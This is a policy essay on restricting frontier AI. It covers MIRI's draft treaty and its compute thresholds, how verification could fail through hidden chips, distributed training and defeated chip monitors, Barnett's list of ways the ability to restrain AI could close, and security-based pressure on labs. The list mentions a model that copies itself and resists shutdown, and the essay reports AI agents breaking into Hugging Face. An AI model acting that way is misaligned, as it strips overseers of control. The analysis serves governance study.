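*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty that goes much further than either bill and would halt advanced AI development. The United States and China would form an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible. People could keep using today's AI systems, but nobody could train substantially better ones.

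The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce these limits, member states would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre.

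The treaty also restricts research, because a limit on compute would not stop developers from finding better algorithms. States would ban work that leads towards superintelligence and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. A state that kept going would face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of its project, which is a form of sabotage.

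Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. They still think the treaty is worth pursuing because they consider the race towards superintelligence more dangerous.

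### What a compute threshold catches, and for how long

The pause in the Sanders bill would stop work on most frontier models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. The earliest was GPT-4, from 2023, so the limit would also cover successors to models that now look ordinary.

The bill's pause at 10^25 operations would still miss some important models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1, which shocked Washington in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. Both are above the treaty's threshold but below the bill's, so the bill would have let an American company train a model equivalent to R1.

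Other lawmakers have chosen higher thresholds. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would make developers take part in a federal testing programme, covers systems that used more than 10^26 operations. The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, at $100 million. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed, that buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, seven times the threshold in the Sanders bill.

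Better algorithms weaken all these limits. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, the compute needed after *t* months is

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) × 2^(−*t*/8)

After two years the exponent is −3, so a developer needs only an eighth of the original computation. A model trained with just under 10^25 operations would then perform as well as one that needs 8 × 10^25 today, and the pause would not cover it. To block models of the same ability, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 1.25 × 10^24.

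Ho and colleagues gave a plausible range of 5 to 14 months for the time it takes the necessary compute to halve, so two years of progress could cut it by a factor of 3 to 28. A regulator who lowers the compute limit too slowly lets dangerous models through, but lowering it too fast would soon require university laboratories to get licenses.

Under the Sanders bill, the new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, which is sensible if the secretary is willing to lower it. Companies would lobby to raise it, and they could argue with some justification that each cut brings in more developers who pose no danger. The Kill Switch Act also provides for annual updates, and it needs them more because its limit is $100 million. That sum buys more operations as computing gets cheaper, so the limit in operations rises even as better algorithms reduce the number a dangerous model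 needs.

Scher and colleagues admit that their own limit has the same weakness. They expect models trained with 10^24 operations to become more capable, "potentially much more", before any treaty could take effect. This is the main reason they also want to restrict research, which would make the treaty far more intrusive than a limit on hardware.

### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

The low limits make small violations hard to find. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, could reach the approval limit of 10^22 operations in about 18 days. It would take about five years to reach the prohibition limit of 10^24. Reaching 10^24 in three months would take about 320 chips, or 40 standard servers, which a government could hide in an ordinary building.

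Large violations would be easier to detect. A secret run of 10^26 operations in three months would need about 32,000 of the same chips and tens of megawatts of electricity. Spies and satellites would have a fair chance of finding that, especially if inspectors already knew how many chips each country had bought. The treaty's low threshold helps because a state could exceed it tenfold and still be some way short of today's largest models, though better algorithms would also shrink this margin.

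Existing chips are probably the weakest point of a treaty. Companies have bought millions of them, and smugglers have moved some across borders to evade American export controls. Scher and colleagues propose searching for them with supply-chain records, intelligence, monitoring of electricity use and surprise inspections. Each government would have to believe the other had declared nearly all its chips, but American officials can't currently say with confidence how many Nvidia chips are in China.

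Inspectors inside a monitored data centre would have to tell whether the chips were running an existing model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. This has become harder in the past few years because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes. Most of the computing in such training goes into generating answers, as it does in ordinary use. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access. They also want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to help with this, but those still need work.

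A ban on research would be the hardest part of a law or treaty to verify. A new algorithm can fit on a few pages, and a researcher can test a small version on chips that no inspector monitors. Whistleblowers might expose a large secret programme in the United States, but they would take much greater risks in China. An American law against such research would also be open to a First Amendment challenge, at least if it stopped people from publishing ideas.

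An article summarised in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* goes further, arguing that a ban would be unenforceable because the US cannot outlaw computational reasoning any more than it can outlaw mathematics. This is a good objection to limits on research but a poor one to limits on training, because frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. That seems plausible for huge training runs but doubtful for algorithms, and they seem to recognise the difference, since they warn that progress could undermine the treaty. It is unclear whether governments could still enforce such a treaty in ten years.

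### An emergency, or unilateral disarmament?

Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in a speech reported in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but thought Congress should act on them anyway because the result would be catastrophic if the fears were right and Congress had not acted. He also argued that when company leaders admit they are losing control of their products, it is irresponsible to let them make those products more powerful.

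Some of the industry's employees agree. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. People who argue against their employers' business deserve to be heard, but the bill's supporters chose which employees to present, and the statements don't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

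In a broader sample, a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues, who cite the survey, argue that society takes strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is fair if the 10 per cent is a meaningful estimate. Engineers base estimates of reactor accidents on the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no one has comparable data on superintelligence. A government can still reasonably act on expert opinion when it has nothing better, but it should be less sure that doing so improves safety.

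Opponents mainly cite the race with China. The day before Sanders introduced his bill, President Trump said at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right, an American ban would hand victory to China, and the article in Inside Telecom calls that "unilateral disarmament".

The usual reply is that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. This is a strong answer for anyone who already thinks superintelligence would escape control, but it will not persuade an official who expects American engineers to solve that problem in time and wants them to do so before Chinese engineers. The two sides disagree more about whether superintelligence can be controlled than about China.

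MIRI's researchers want a ban more than almost anyone, but their estimates give its critics some support. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might buy a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The Sanders bill would impose its pause immediately and only direct the new department and the State Department to seek agreements abroad. Asked about this order, Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments. His reply supports regulation in general but doesn't address what would happen once a Chinese company caught up.

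A better defence of acting first is that the United States can hardly ask China to stop racing if it refuses to slow down itself. An American law would also show Chinese leaders that the offer of a treaty was serious. But China might then have less reason to sign, because it would already have what it wanted from the United States. Congress could reduce that risk by making the pause lapse after a year unless China accepted similar limits, so that neither side would have to trust the other for long.

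Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described a less drastic option, which is to raise the limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve. That would give developers a reason to solve the control problem, which a permanent ban does not, but someone independent would have to judge whether they had solved it.

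### Talks with China and votes in Congress

Xi Jinping was on a state visit to Washington the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

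On 25 September the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. These could help in a crisis like the one in July, if agents from one country attacked computers in the other and each government needed to know whether the attack was deliberate. But a channel for warnings does not limit training runs. The draft treaty would require countries to let a rival's inspectors count their chips, which takes much more trust than telling a rival about an accident.

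In Congress, the Kill Switch Act has the better prospects because it has sponsors from both parties and would require less. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but on 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, when his party takes control of the chamber, so he will be well placed to try again.

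The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not left committee either. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of its original sponsors, wants it at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". A Democratic House could pass it, but the bill would still have to pass the Senate and be signed by the president, who wants to win the AI race that the bill would end.

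## Does the ability to restrict AI shrink as AI spreads?

A ban that Congress passes in 2032 may be much harder to enforce than one it passes in 2027. By then more countries may have the chips needed to train advanced AI, and better algorithms may let a small laboratory train models that only a giant company can train today. This possibility gives governments a reason to act before they know how dangerous AI is.

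David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston, described this problem for technology in general in 1980. He argued that nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to control, and that once the effects are obvious, control has become slow and expensive.

### What governments could lose

In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper from August, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later want to. By Barnett's definition, they will be able to if major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions after coming to see further frontier development as unacceptably risky. The definition is about capacity, so someone who thinks the Sanders ban is foolish could still want a later president to be able to enforce a ban.

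Barnett has in mind a regime like MIRI's draft treaty, which limits training compute and moves chips into monitored data centres. The regime depends on the fact that training a model takes far more chips than running it. A frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could find a training cluster far more easily than a cluster of a few chips, so Barnett wants to stop "catastrophically dangerous" models before anyone trains them. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either.

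That category is broad, because AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and whether that help is "substantial" is a matter of degree. Barnett counts existing systems as safe enough to keep running, but a strict reader of the definition could conclude that the window had closed before the paper appeared.

Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

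| What goes wrong | How it weakens restraint | Reversing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hardware** | | |
| Governments can't find existing chips | smugglers, stockpiling states and secret military sites hide them | difficult |
| Governments can't track new chips | more factories in more countries make them | difficult |
| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | states stop trusting remote checks and may have to switch chips off | possible |
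| **Training limits** | | |
| Distributed training | many small, legal clusters train one large model together | difficult |
| Better algorithms | a dangerous model needs less compute | almost impossible |
| New methods, or longer running times | ability no longer depends mainly on training compute | almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | researchers move abroad or work in secret state programmes | difficult |
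| **Dangerous models** | | |
| Someone trains one | nobody can prove that every copy is gone | almost impossible |
| The weights get out | anyone with a small cluster can run it | almost impossible |
| A model survives on its own | it finds computing power, copies itself and resists shutdown | almost impossible |
| **Politics** | | |
| Society depends on AI | restraint costs more, and voters oppose it | difficult |
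| AI companies gain influence | they lobby and may use their own models to persuade people | possible |
| States refuse inspections | no government trusts its rivals to comply | possible |
| Nobody punishes violations | cheating pays | possible |
| Geopolitics changes | more countries develop AI, or the US and China go to war | difficult |

The five losses that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy easily. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a pocket-sized drive, and developers save many copies during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If China wanted proof that OpenAI had deleted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could not provide it, even if it had deleted every copy.

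Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in a little over four years. At the fast rate, it would do so in less than 14 months. A government that can't tell which estimate is right doesn't know how long it has to decide.

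Restrictions on hardware can work for longer, because most AI computing power still sits in a few large data centres and a new way of making chips usually takes decades to mature. But untracked chips become a bigger problem once developers can link small clusters, and every improvement in algorithms makes each untracked chip more useful.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and MIRI wants a halt anyway. I expect most specialists would accept the software ratings, since they follow from how easy it is to copy files. Some of the political ratings look too hopeful. Barnett rates company influence as reversible, for example, but a company with influence over a legislature will use it to keep that influence.

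### Acting without a warning

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before someone trains a model, what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early.

But if nobody can tell when AI will become too widespread to restrict, that uncertainty can be used to argue for acting at almost any date, even after it is too late. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog essay, says humanity may have had no plausible way back once DeepSeek's R1 was in circulation. That claim can't be disproved, and it doesn't help governments decide what to do.

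Barnett's better argument is that keeping the option open costs little compared with a ban. The paper proposes five measures:

- Track existing chips. Governments would look for stockpiles, act against smugglers and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Small buyers would rent computing power instead of owning chips.
- Keep chip-making in a few places, by controlling exports of the machines it needs.
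- Develop monitors that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand tampering by a state.
- Find out what models can do. Developers would have to report abilities, incidents and chip holdings, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Governments might also station inspectors in companies permanently, as American regulators do in nuclear plants.
- Talk to China, for example by exchanging the locations of large data centres and news of what each side's unreleased models can do.

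The US government has started on some of this, though not necessarily because of Barnett. Its September agreement with China created a channel for reporting incidents, and the November export rule requires suppliers to find out who rents large amounts of computing power abroad. But it has also approved H200 sales to China, which Barnett counts among the trends that are shortening the time left to restrict AI.

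The second measure may be self-defeating. China is keeping out foreign chips to build up its own industry, largely because of American controls. If it succeeds, there will be two supply chains instead of one, and the United States will control only one of them. Barnett would presumably answer that controls on manufacturing equipment, unlike controls on chips, make such an industry much harder to build. That is true, but nobody knows how long it will remain so.

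### Handing work to machines because rivals do

Barnett treats dependence on AI as one of fifteen obstacles, while Kulveit and colleagues consider it the main danger. People can influence firms and states by voting or buying elsewhere, and by refusing to work. The ability to refuse work matters even when nobody uses it, because a government that needs workers and soldiers has to keep them alive and reasonably content.

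Competition pushes companies to replace their staff with AI, and states to replace officials and soldiers. As companies grow richer from AI, they can spend more on politics and the media, which makes it harder to pass laws that would slow them down. By the time most people want to reverse the process, going on strike would give them no leverage, because AI would already be doing their jobs.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models one part of this mechanism. In the model, workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts every firm in the market, while the firm that automated keeps the whole saving. More competition makes the outcome worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation saves a firm 10 but costs all the firms together 30 in lost sales, split equally. If there are two firms, each loses 15 by automating, so neither does. If there are five, each loses only 6 by automating, so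 they all do. But each firm also loses 6 whenever one of the others automates, so each saves 10 and loses 30. A tax on automation could fix this, as long as the state is still willing to collect it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could give up control to AI in steps too small to detect until people have already ceded authority.

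People can rely on a machine without losing power to it. A patient who follows good medical advice has lost nothing. Likewise, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, holds that deferring to a model is harmful only in some cases, such as when it leaves the user with a distorted picture of reality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

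Governments can check the second condition. Phasing out Claude in six months was inconvenient for the Pentagon but feasible, partly because other companies sold similar models. It would have been much harder if the Pentagon had needed to replace AI with people it no longer employed. Institutions could test how dependent they are on AI by regularly doing a task without it and recording how long they take to recover.

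Barnett's measures would do little about this kind of dependence. A limit on training leaves existing models in use, which Barnett wants because restraint then means giving up less. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other rules, including human oversight of key decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that these rules would work, since an AI system could pay a person to sign on its behalf. Human reviewers may also stop objecting if they know that the machine is usually right and that objecting slows everyone down.

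### Does it need disloyal machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, rejects the argument's inference that if people earn no wages, they have no power. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. These owners can have AI invest for them, and states can tax the proceeds. This would leave most people dependent on a small group, but it would not disempower everyone.

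According to the post, that small group would also have to lose control, and it is hard to see how that would happen. A few dozen people run the leading companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI systems are loyal and truthful, those systems will warn them that competition is leading to disaster, and a group that small should be able to reach a deal. The post concludes that the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Its guess is that a world in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

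A commenter who appears to be Kulveit replies to the post that someone can formally own an institution without controlling it. Medieval kings could spend the money their tax officials collected. The successor to those officials, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say over them. Similarly, an AI system that serves a ministry may be loyal to the ministry rather than to the minister. Another commenter points out that Charles I fought for his powers and was executed. This supports the critics, because it suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing power and resist. But later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully once resistance looked hopeless.

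The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), finds no argument that AI systems would collude against people, and expects "checks and balances forever". This is a good answer to fears of a machine uprising, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the damage to come from competition between AI systems instead. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds that owners will let many systems act on their own, because supervision is slow and supervised systems will lose to unsupervised ones. Decentralisation would keep a tyrant from monopolising a powerful model, but once thousands of people hold copies, no government can switch it off.

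*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, although people also react to what they expect technology to do and organise against it. Events in 2026 give this some support, since members of Congress introduced both the Kill Switch Act and the bill to ban superintelligence after the Hugging Face break-in. Barnett also allows that job losses could turn the public against AI. So the will to restrict AI can grow even as the technical means of doing so shrink. In the June order against Anthropic, officials claimed a power over hosted models that they had never used before. Neither bill has left committee, though, and opposition will come too late if it succeeds only after the weights are public.

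Much of the dispute depends on whether people would still lose power if everyone had a faithful AI to represent them and manage their assets. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raised this question, thought that Kulveit and colleagues would say yes, and disagreed with them. If the commenter is right, governments should work on making AI loyal and widely available, and restrictions on ordinary use would hinder this. If not, governments have to limit how far institutions rely on AI, however well it behaves.

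*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving the problem until it appears, since a slow process gives people time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them. That is sensible if people can still act on what they learn, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they can.

### Would rulers block AI or use it?

A government may keep the ability to restrict AI but never want to use it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between rivals to deploy artificial general intelligence that might ruin them both. In the model, a worse possible catastrophe doesn't make the rivals more careful, because waiting doesn't protect them from it. A player who waits either falls under the power of a rival whose system works or shares in the ruin when the rival's system fails.

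This conclusion holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, as it might under a deal with inspections, the size of the catastrophe matters again. According to the post, a few leaders could easily reach such a deal, but the post also describes a world in which it fails. In that world, about twenty companies and several blocs of countries are competing. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to agree, some of them believe their own propaganda, and no country will let a rival's AI inspect its own AI.

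So far the American government has restricted other people's use of AI while seeking more AI for itself. It cut foreigners off from Mythos, which the NSA was reportedly among the first agencies to deploy, and it punished Anthropic for limiting military use. A government worried about misuse would act this way, but so would rulers who want AI analysts and soldiers because they can't resign.

Rulers who fear losing control have a selfish reason to be cautious, but only if they hear about the danger in time. OpenAI, for example, missed its own warning signs before the July break-in.

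If power does end up with a few people, they may still be able to restrict AI. Barnett's definition requires only that major governments could impose restrictions. A dictator with loyal AI could meet it by being able to ban everyone else's AI overnight, even though the public would have no say in how he used that power.

### Waiting or acting now, with invented numbers

A simple model shows what the case for early action depends on. A government that waits faces an expected cost of

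*p* × [*q* × *C* + (1 − *q*) × *L*]

where *p* is the chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, *q* the chance that restriction still works later, *C* the cost of restricting then, and *L* the loss if it no longer works. All the numbers here are invented: *p* = 0.1, *C* = 80 and *L* = 1000. Restricting now costs 60, which the government pays whether or not the danger is real.

| Choice | Expected cost |
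| --- | --- |
| Restrict now | 60 |
| Wait, with *q* = 0.5 | 54 |
| Wait, with *q* = 0.2 | 81.6 |
| Spend 5 to raise *q* to 0.9, then wait | 22.2 |

Waiting is slightly better than acting now if restriction has a 50% chance of working later, but clearly worse if the chance is 20%. The two choices are equally good when this chance, *q*, is about 0.43, and nobody can estimate *q* that precisely.

The last row is Barnett's proposal, which remains worthwhile under a much wider range of guesses. Starting from *q* = 0.5, spending 5 to reach 0.9 is worthwhile if the chance of danger, *p*, is more than about 1.4 per cent. If *p* is 0.1, the proposal is worthwhile even if it raises *q* by only six percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger unlikely can therefore reject a ban and still support tracking chips.

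*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds a similar middle course for firms deciding whether to adopt AI. Instead of committing or waiting, they can pay for a small trial that teaches them something. The paper cautions that waiting is a true option only if whoever waits has a credible right to act later and a limited downside. A government that waits to restrict AI may have neither. The value of *q* measures how credible its right is, and its downside, *L*, could be enormous.

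The model assumes that the government learns about the danger in time to respond. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws the lesson from climate policy that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the system changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour acting early. With AI, both the learning and the changes are fast, and if Barnett is right that the thresholds are invisible, officials may learn a great deal about AI models without learning where the thresholds are.

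It also allows only for restricting or not restricting, though a government could instead slow adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that a society that is still learning about a technology's risks should adopt it gradually, and that firms adopt it too fast when they don't bear all the damage. They give the example of putting chatbots into secondary schools, which may be impossible to undo even if it becomes clear that students learn less.

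The most serious omission is that early restriction may fail, since the figure of 60 is correct only if it always works. If it has an 80% chance of working and cannot be tried again, the expected loss from restricting now is 60 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1000 = 80. That is far more than the loss from waiting at *q* = 0.5 and only slightly less than the loss from waiting at *q* = 0.2. A ban in one country could easily fail in this way, because developers elsewhere would continue their work.

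A government could also abuse the powers it takes. If a restriction carries a 5 per cent chance of an abuse that causes a loss of 500, that risk adds 25 to the expected loss from acting now. Barnett's cheaper measures carry some of this risk too, since officials who know where every large cluster is and what every laboratory is working on can use that knowledge against a critic. With the same 25 added, the expected loss from keeping the option open would be 47.2, still less than the 54 from waiting. If the chance of abuse were 7 per cent, it would be 57.2, and the government would do better to build nothing and wait.

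## Who checks a government that restricts AI for security reasons?

Officials are less likely to abuse a power to restrict AI if outsiders can find out what they did and a court or legislature can reverse it. A claim of national security makes both harder, sometimes for good reasons.

### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with authority declares that something people value, such as the state, faces a threat to its existence, and asks for measures that the normal rules would not allow. This attempt at securitisation succeeds if the people whose consent matters, such as voters or a parliament, accept the claim and let officials break the rules.

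In securitisation theory, a government can securitise a real danger or an invented one, and either way fewer people take part in the decision. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can demand evidence and propose milder measures.

RUSI applies the theory to the question of who may use frontier models. Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the American testing centre has a new national-security mandate, and some independent evaluators are also shifting their work toward security. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some of this attention, but objects that a small group now decides who gets access, on terms nobody else can see. It also worries that the focus on the strongest models distracts from more routine measures, such as better authentication and resistance to phishing.

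The theory's idea that officials must persuade an audience fits the June order against Anthropic badly. The Commerce Department didn't have to persuade one, because it claimed to be using a power that Congress had granted eight years earlier. Buzan and his co-authors allow for this. When a threat keeps recurring, states build permanent institutions to deal with it, and officials no longer have to argue each case. Export control is one such institution, and the American system dates from the Cold War. People who want more debate about AI restrictions therefore have to look at existing statutes as well as what officials are saying now.

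### What a security claim does to the usual checks

The most basic check is a published rule, since a company that knows the rule can follow it and later prove that it did. But the threshold in Trump's executive order is classified. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order also doesn't define "trusted partner" or say how long the partners' early access lasts, so the government and a developer could keep a model among those partners indefinitely. Nothing like that has happened so far, and the public got GPT-5.6 after 13 days. But the Center for American Progress notes that the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, which no published rule would forbid. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the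 approval system was "almost vibes-based."

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires American agencies to explain their decisions. But it exempts military and foreign affairs from its rules on public notice and comment, and the 2018 export-control statute exempts decisions made under that statute from nearly all of the 1946 act. Written reasons matter because they can be checked and shown to be wrong. Judge Lin could show what was missing from the Pentagon's case against Anthropic partly because the Pentagon had set it out in a memo.

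The same exemption removes the usual ground for suing over an export order. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but judges hesitate to second-guess security decisions, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Pentagon case. Judges also may not see the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report contained secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

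Legislators can change the law and withhold money, but they can't debate secret information in public, and often they don't have it. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed Jay Clayton's appointment to lead the Super Intelligence Force. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, he added that "we still do not know" what authority the role has, or whether it includes reviewing the most advanced models. If Warner doesn't know, few other members of Congress will. Participants in the Force's first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites, so Congress had nothing to vote on.

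Independent evaluators could tell the public whether a model is as dangerous as officials say, if they were allowed to test it. About 40 specialists met in May to work out what adequate access would be, but RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that there is still no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards. Security is also a legitimate reason to turn evaluators away. A RUSI study by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert found that evaluators' access is itself a security problem, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. The government's own testers at CAISI are part of the Commerce Department, so they would have had to contradict their own department to dispute the June order.

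Journalists have arguably done the most to check the administration so far. Outsiders could examine the legal basis of the June order only because Bloomberg published the letter four days after it was sent. Classification makes such leaks riskier for officials, and companies also have reasons to stay quiet. For example, the Pentagon's memo listed Anthropic's hostility in the press as part of the risk. Reporters can reveal that officials cited a jailbreak, but they can't run the tests themselves, so they need someone with access to say whether it was serious.

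### Requests with a threat behind them

Officials can avoid most of these checks by asking instead of ordering, because a request has no legal basis to challenge and leaves little for a court to review. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that opposes regulating AI but shapes the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion by late June in its post *What Should Be Done* (2026).

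A company may have reason to give in to the threat of an order even if it doesn't think the order very likely. OpenAI's wide release of GPT-5.6 came 13 days late, and Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. If a day's delay and a day offline harm a company equally, it loses less by complying when it thinks the chance of an order is above 13/19, or about 68 per cent. But an order takes away a product that customers already depend on. If that makes each day offline twice as harmful, the threshold falls to about 34 per cent.

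Officials raised that estimate in the autumn. A White House official named export controls as one possible penalty, and on 19 October The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* described an interview in which the Pentagon's Emil Michael agreed. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) adds that he mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another tool. Michael also said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model in June and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was, but other companies will remember Michael's version when an official contacts them.

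Michael cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent, but they give his argument mixed support. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued over a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Courts can check export controls on software, but this ruling took four years, and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year.

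Michael's threat is more awkward because he is also a vice chair of the Force, where he is building the system through which companies will warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. A company that promptly reports a jailbreak may be supplying evidence for an order against itself, but the Force has told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated". The safest course for a company might therefore be not to look very hard for jailbreaks, even though the government needs companies to find them.

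American courts have a doctrine against disguised government threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A policeman then visited to ask what they had done about the books. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban anything. The doctrine protects speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. The case also reached court only because the publishers sued after the main distributor had complied. A developer that has given in to a threat rarely wants to sue, so its customers may have to bring the challenge.

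A government can also use pressure to get things that have little to do with safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, and that even if the first concessions serve the public, later ones may restrict speech. Bargaining already goes beyond the flaw at issue, since Anthropic has promised computing power for government research. RUSI adds that each company now negotiates alone. A common standard wouldn't remove the pressure, but it would give a company a stronger basis for refusing.

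A Just Security essay suggests that the largest companies like this arrangement because it makes them trusted partners and keeps newcomers out. The essay appeared before the June letter, and OpenAI has since been less enthusiastic. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such government review should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI may prefer an informal system it can influence to a formal one, but it evidently disliked having its launch limited.

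### The case for secrecy and speed

Publishing the threshold for review can help foreign spies and developers who want to avoid review. If the government announced that it reviews any model able to take over a simulated company network without help, a foreign intelligence service would learn which models were worth stealing. A developer could train its model to stay just below the threshold, as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the export limits. If the test itself is public, a developer can also train a model to pass it without making the model any safer.

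Explaining a decision to restrict an AI system can itself harm security. If officials learned from an intercepted message that a hostile group had a working jailbreak, they could lose the source by telling the developer's lawyers how they knew. Other groups might learn where to look for a jailbreak from even a vague explanation.

Delay can also be dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face credentials on a Friday and had carried out a major attack by Monday. A government that had to give notice and wait for a hearing would not have held the hearing by then. Attackers would also learn from the notice that a model was unusually useful and that they had a week left to use it. Ordinary rulemaking is even slower, and by the time an agency has collected comments on a rule, developers may have moved on to systems the rule didn't anticipate.

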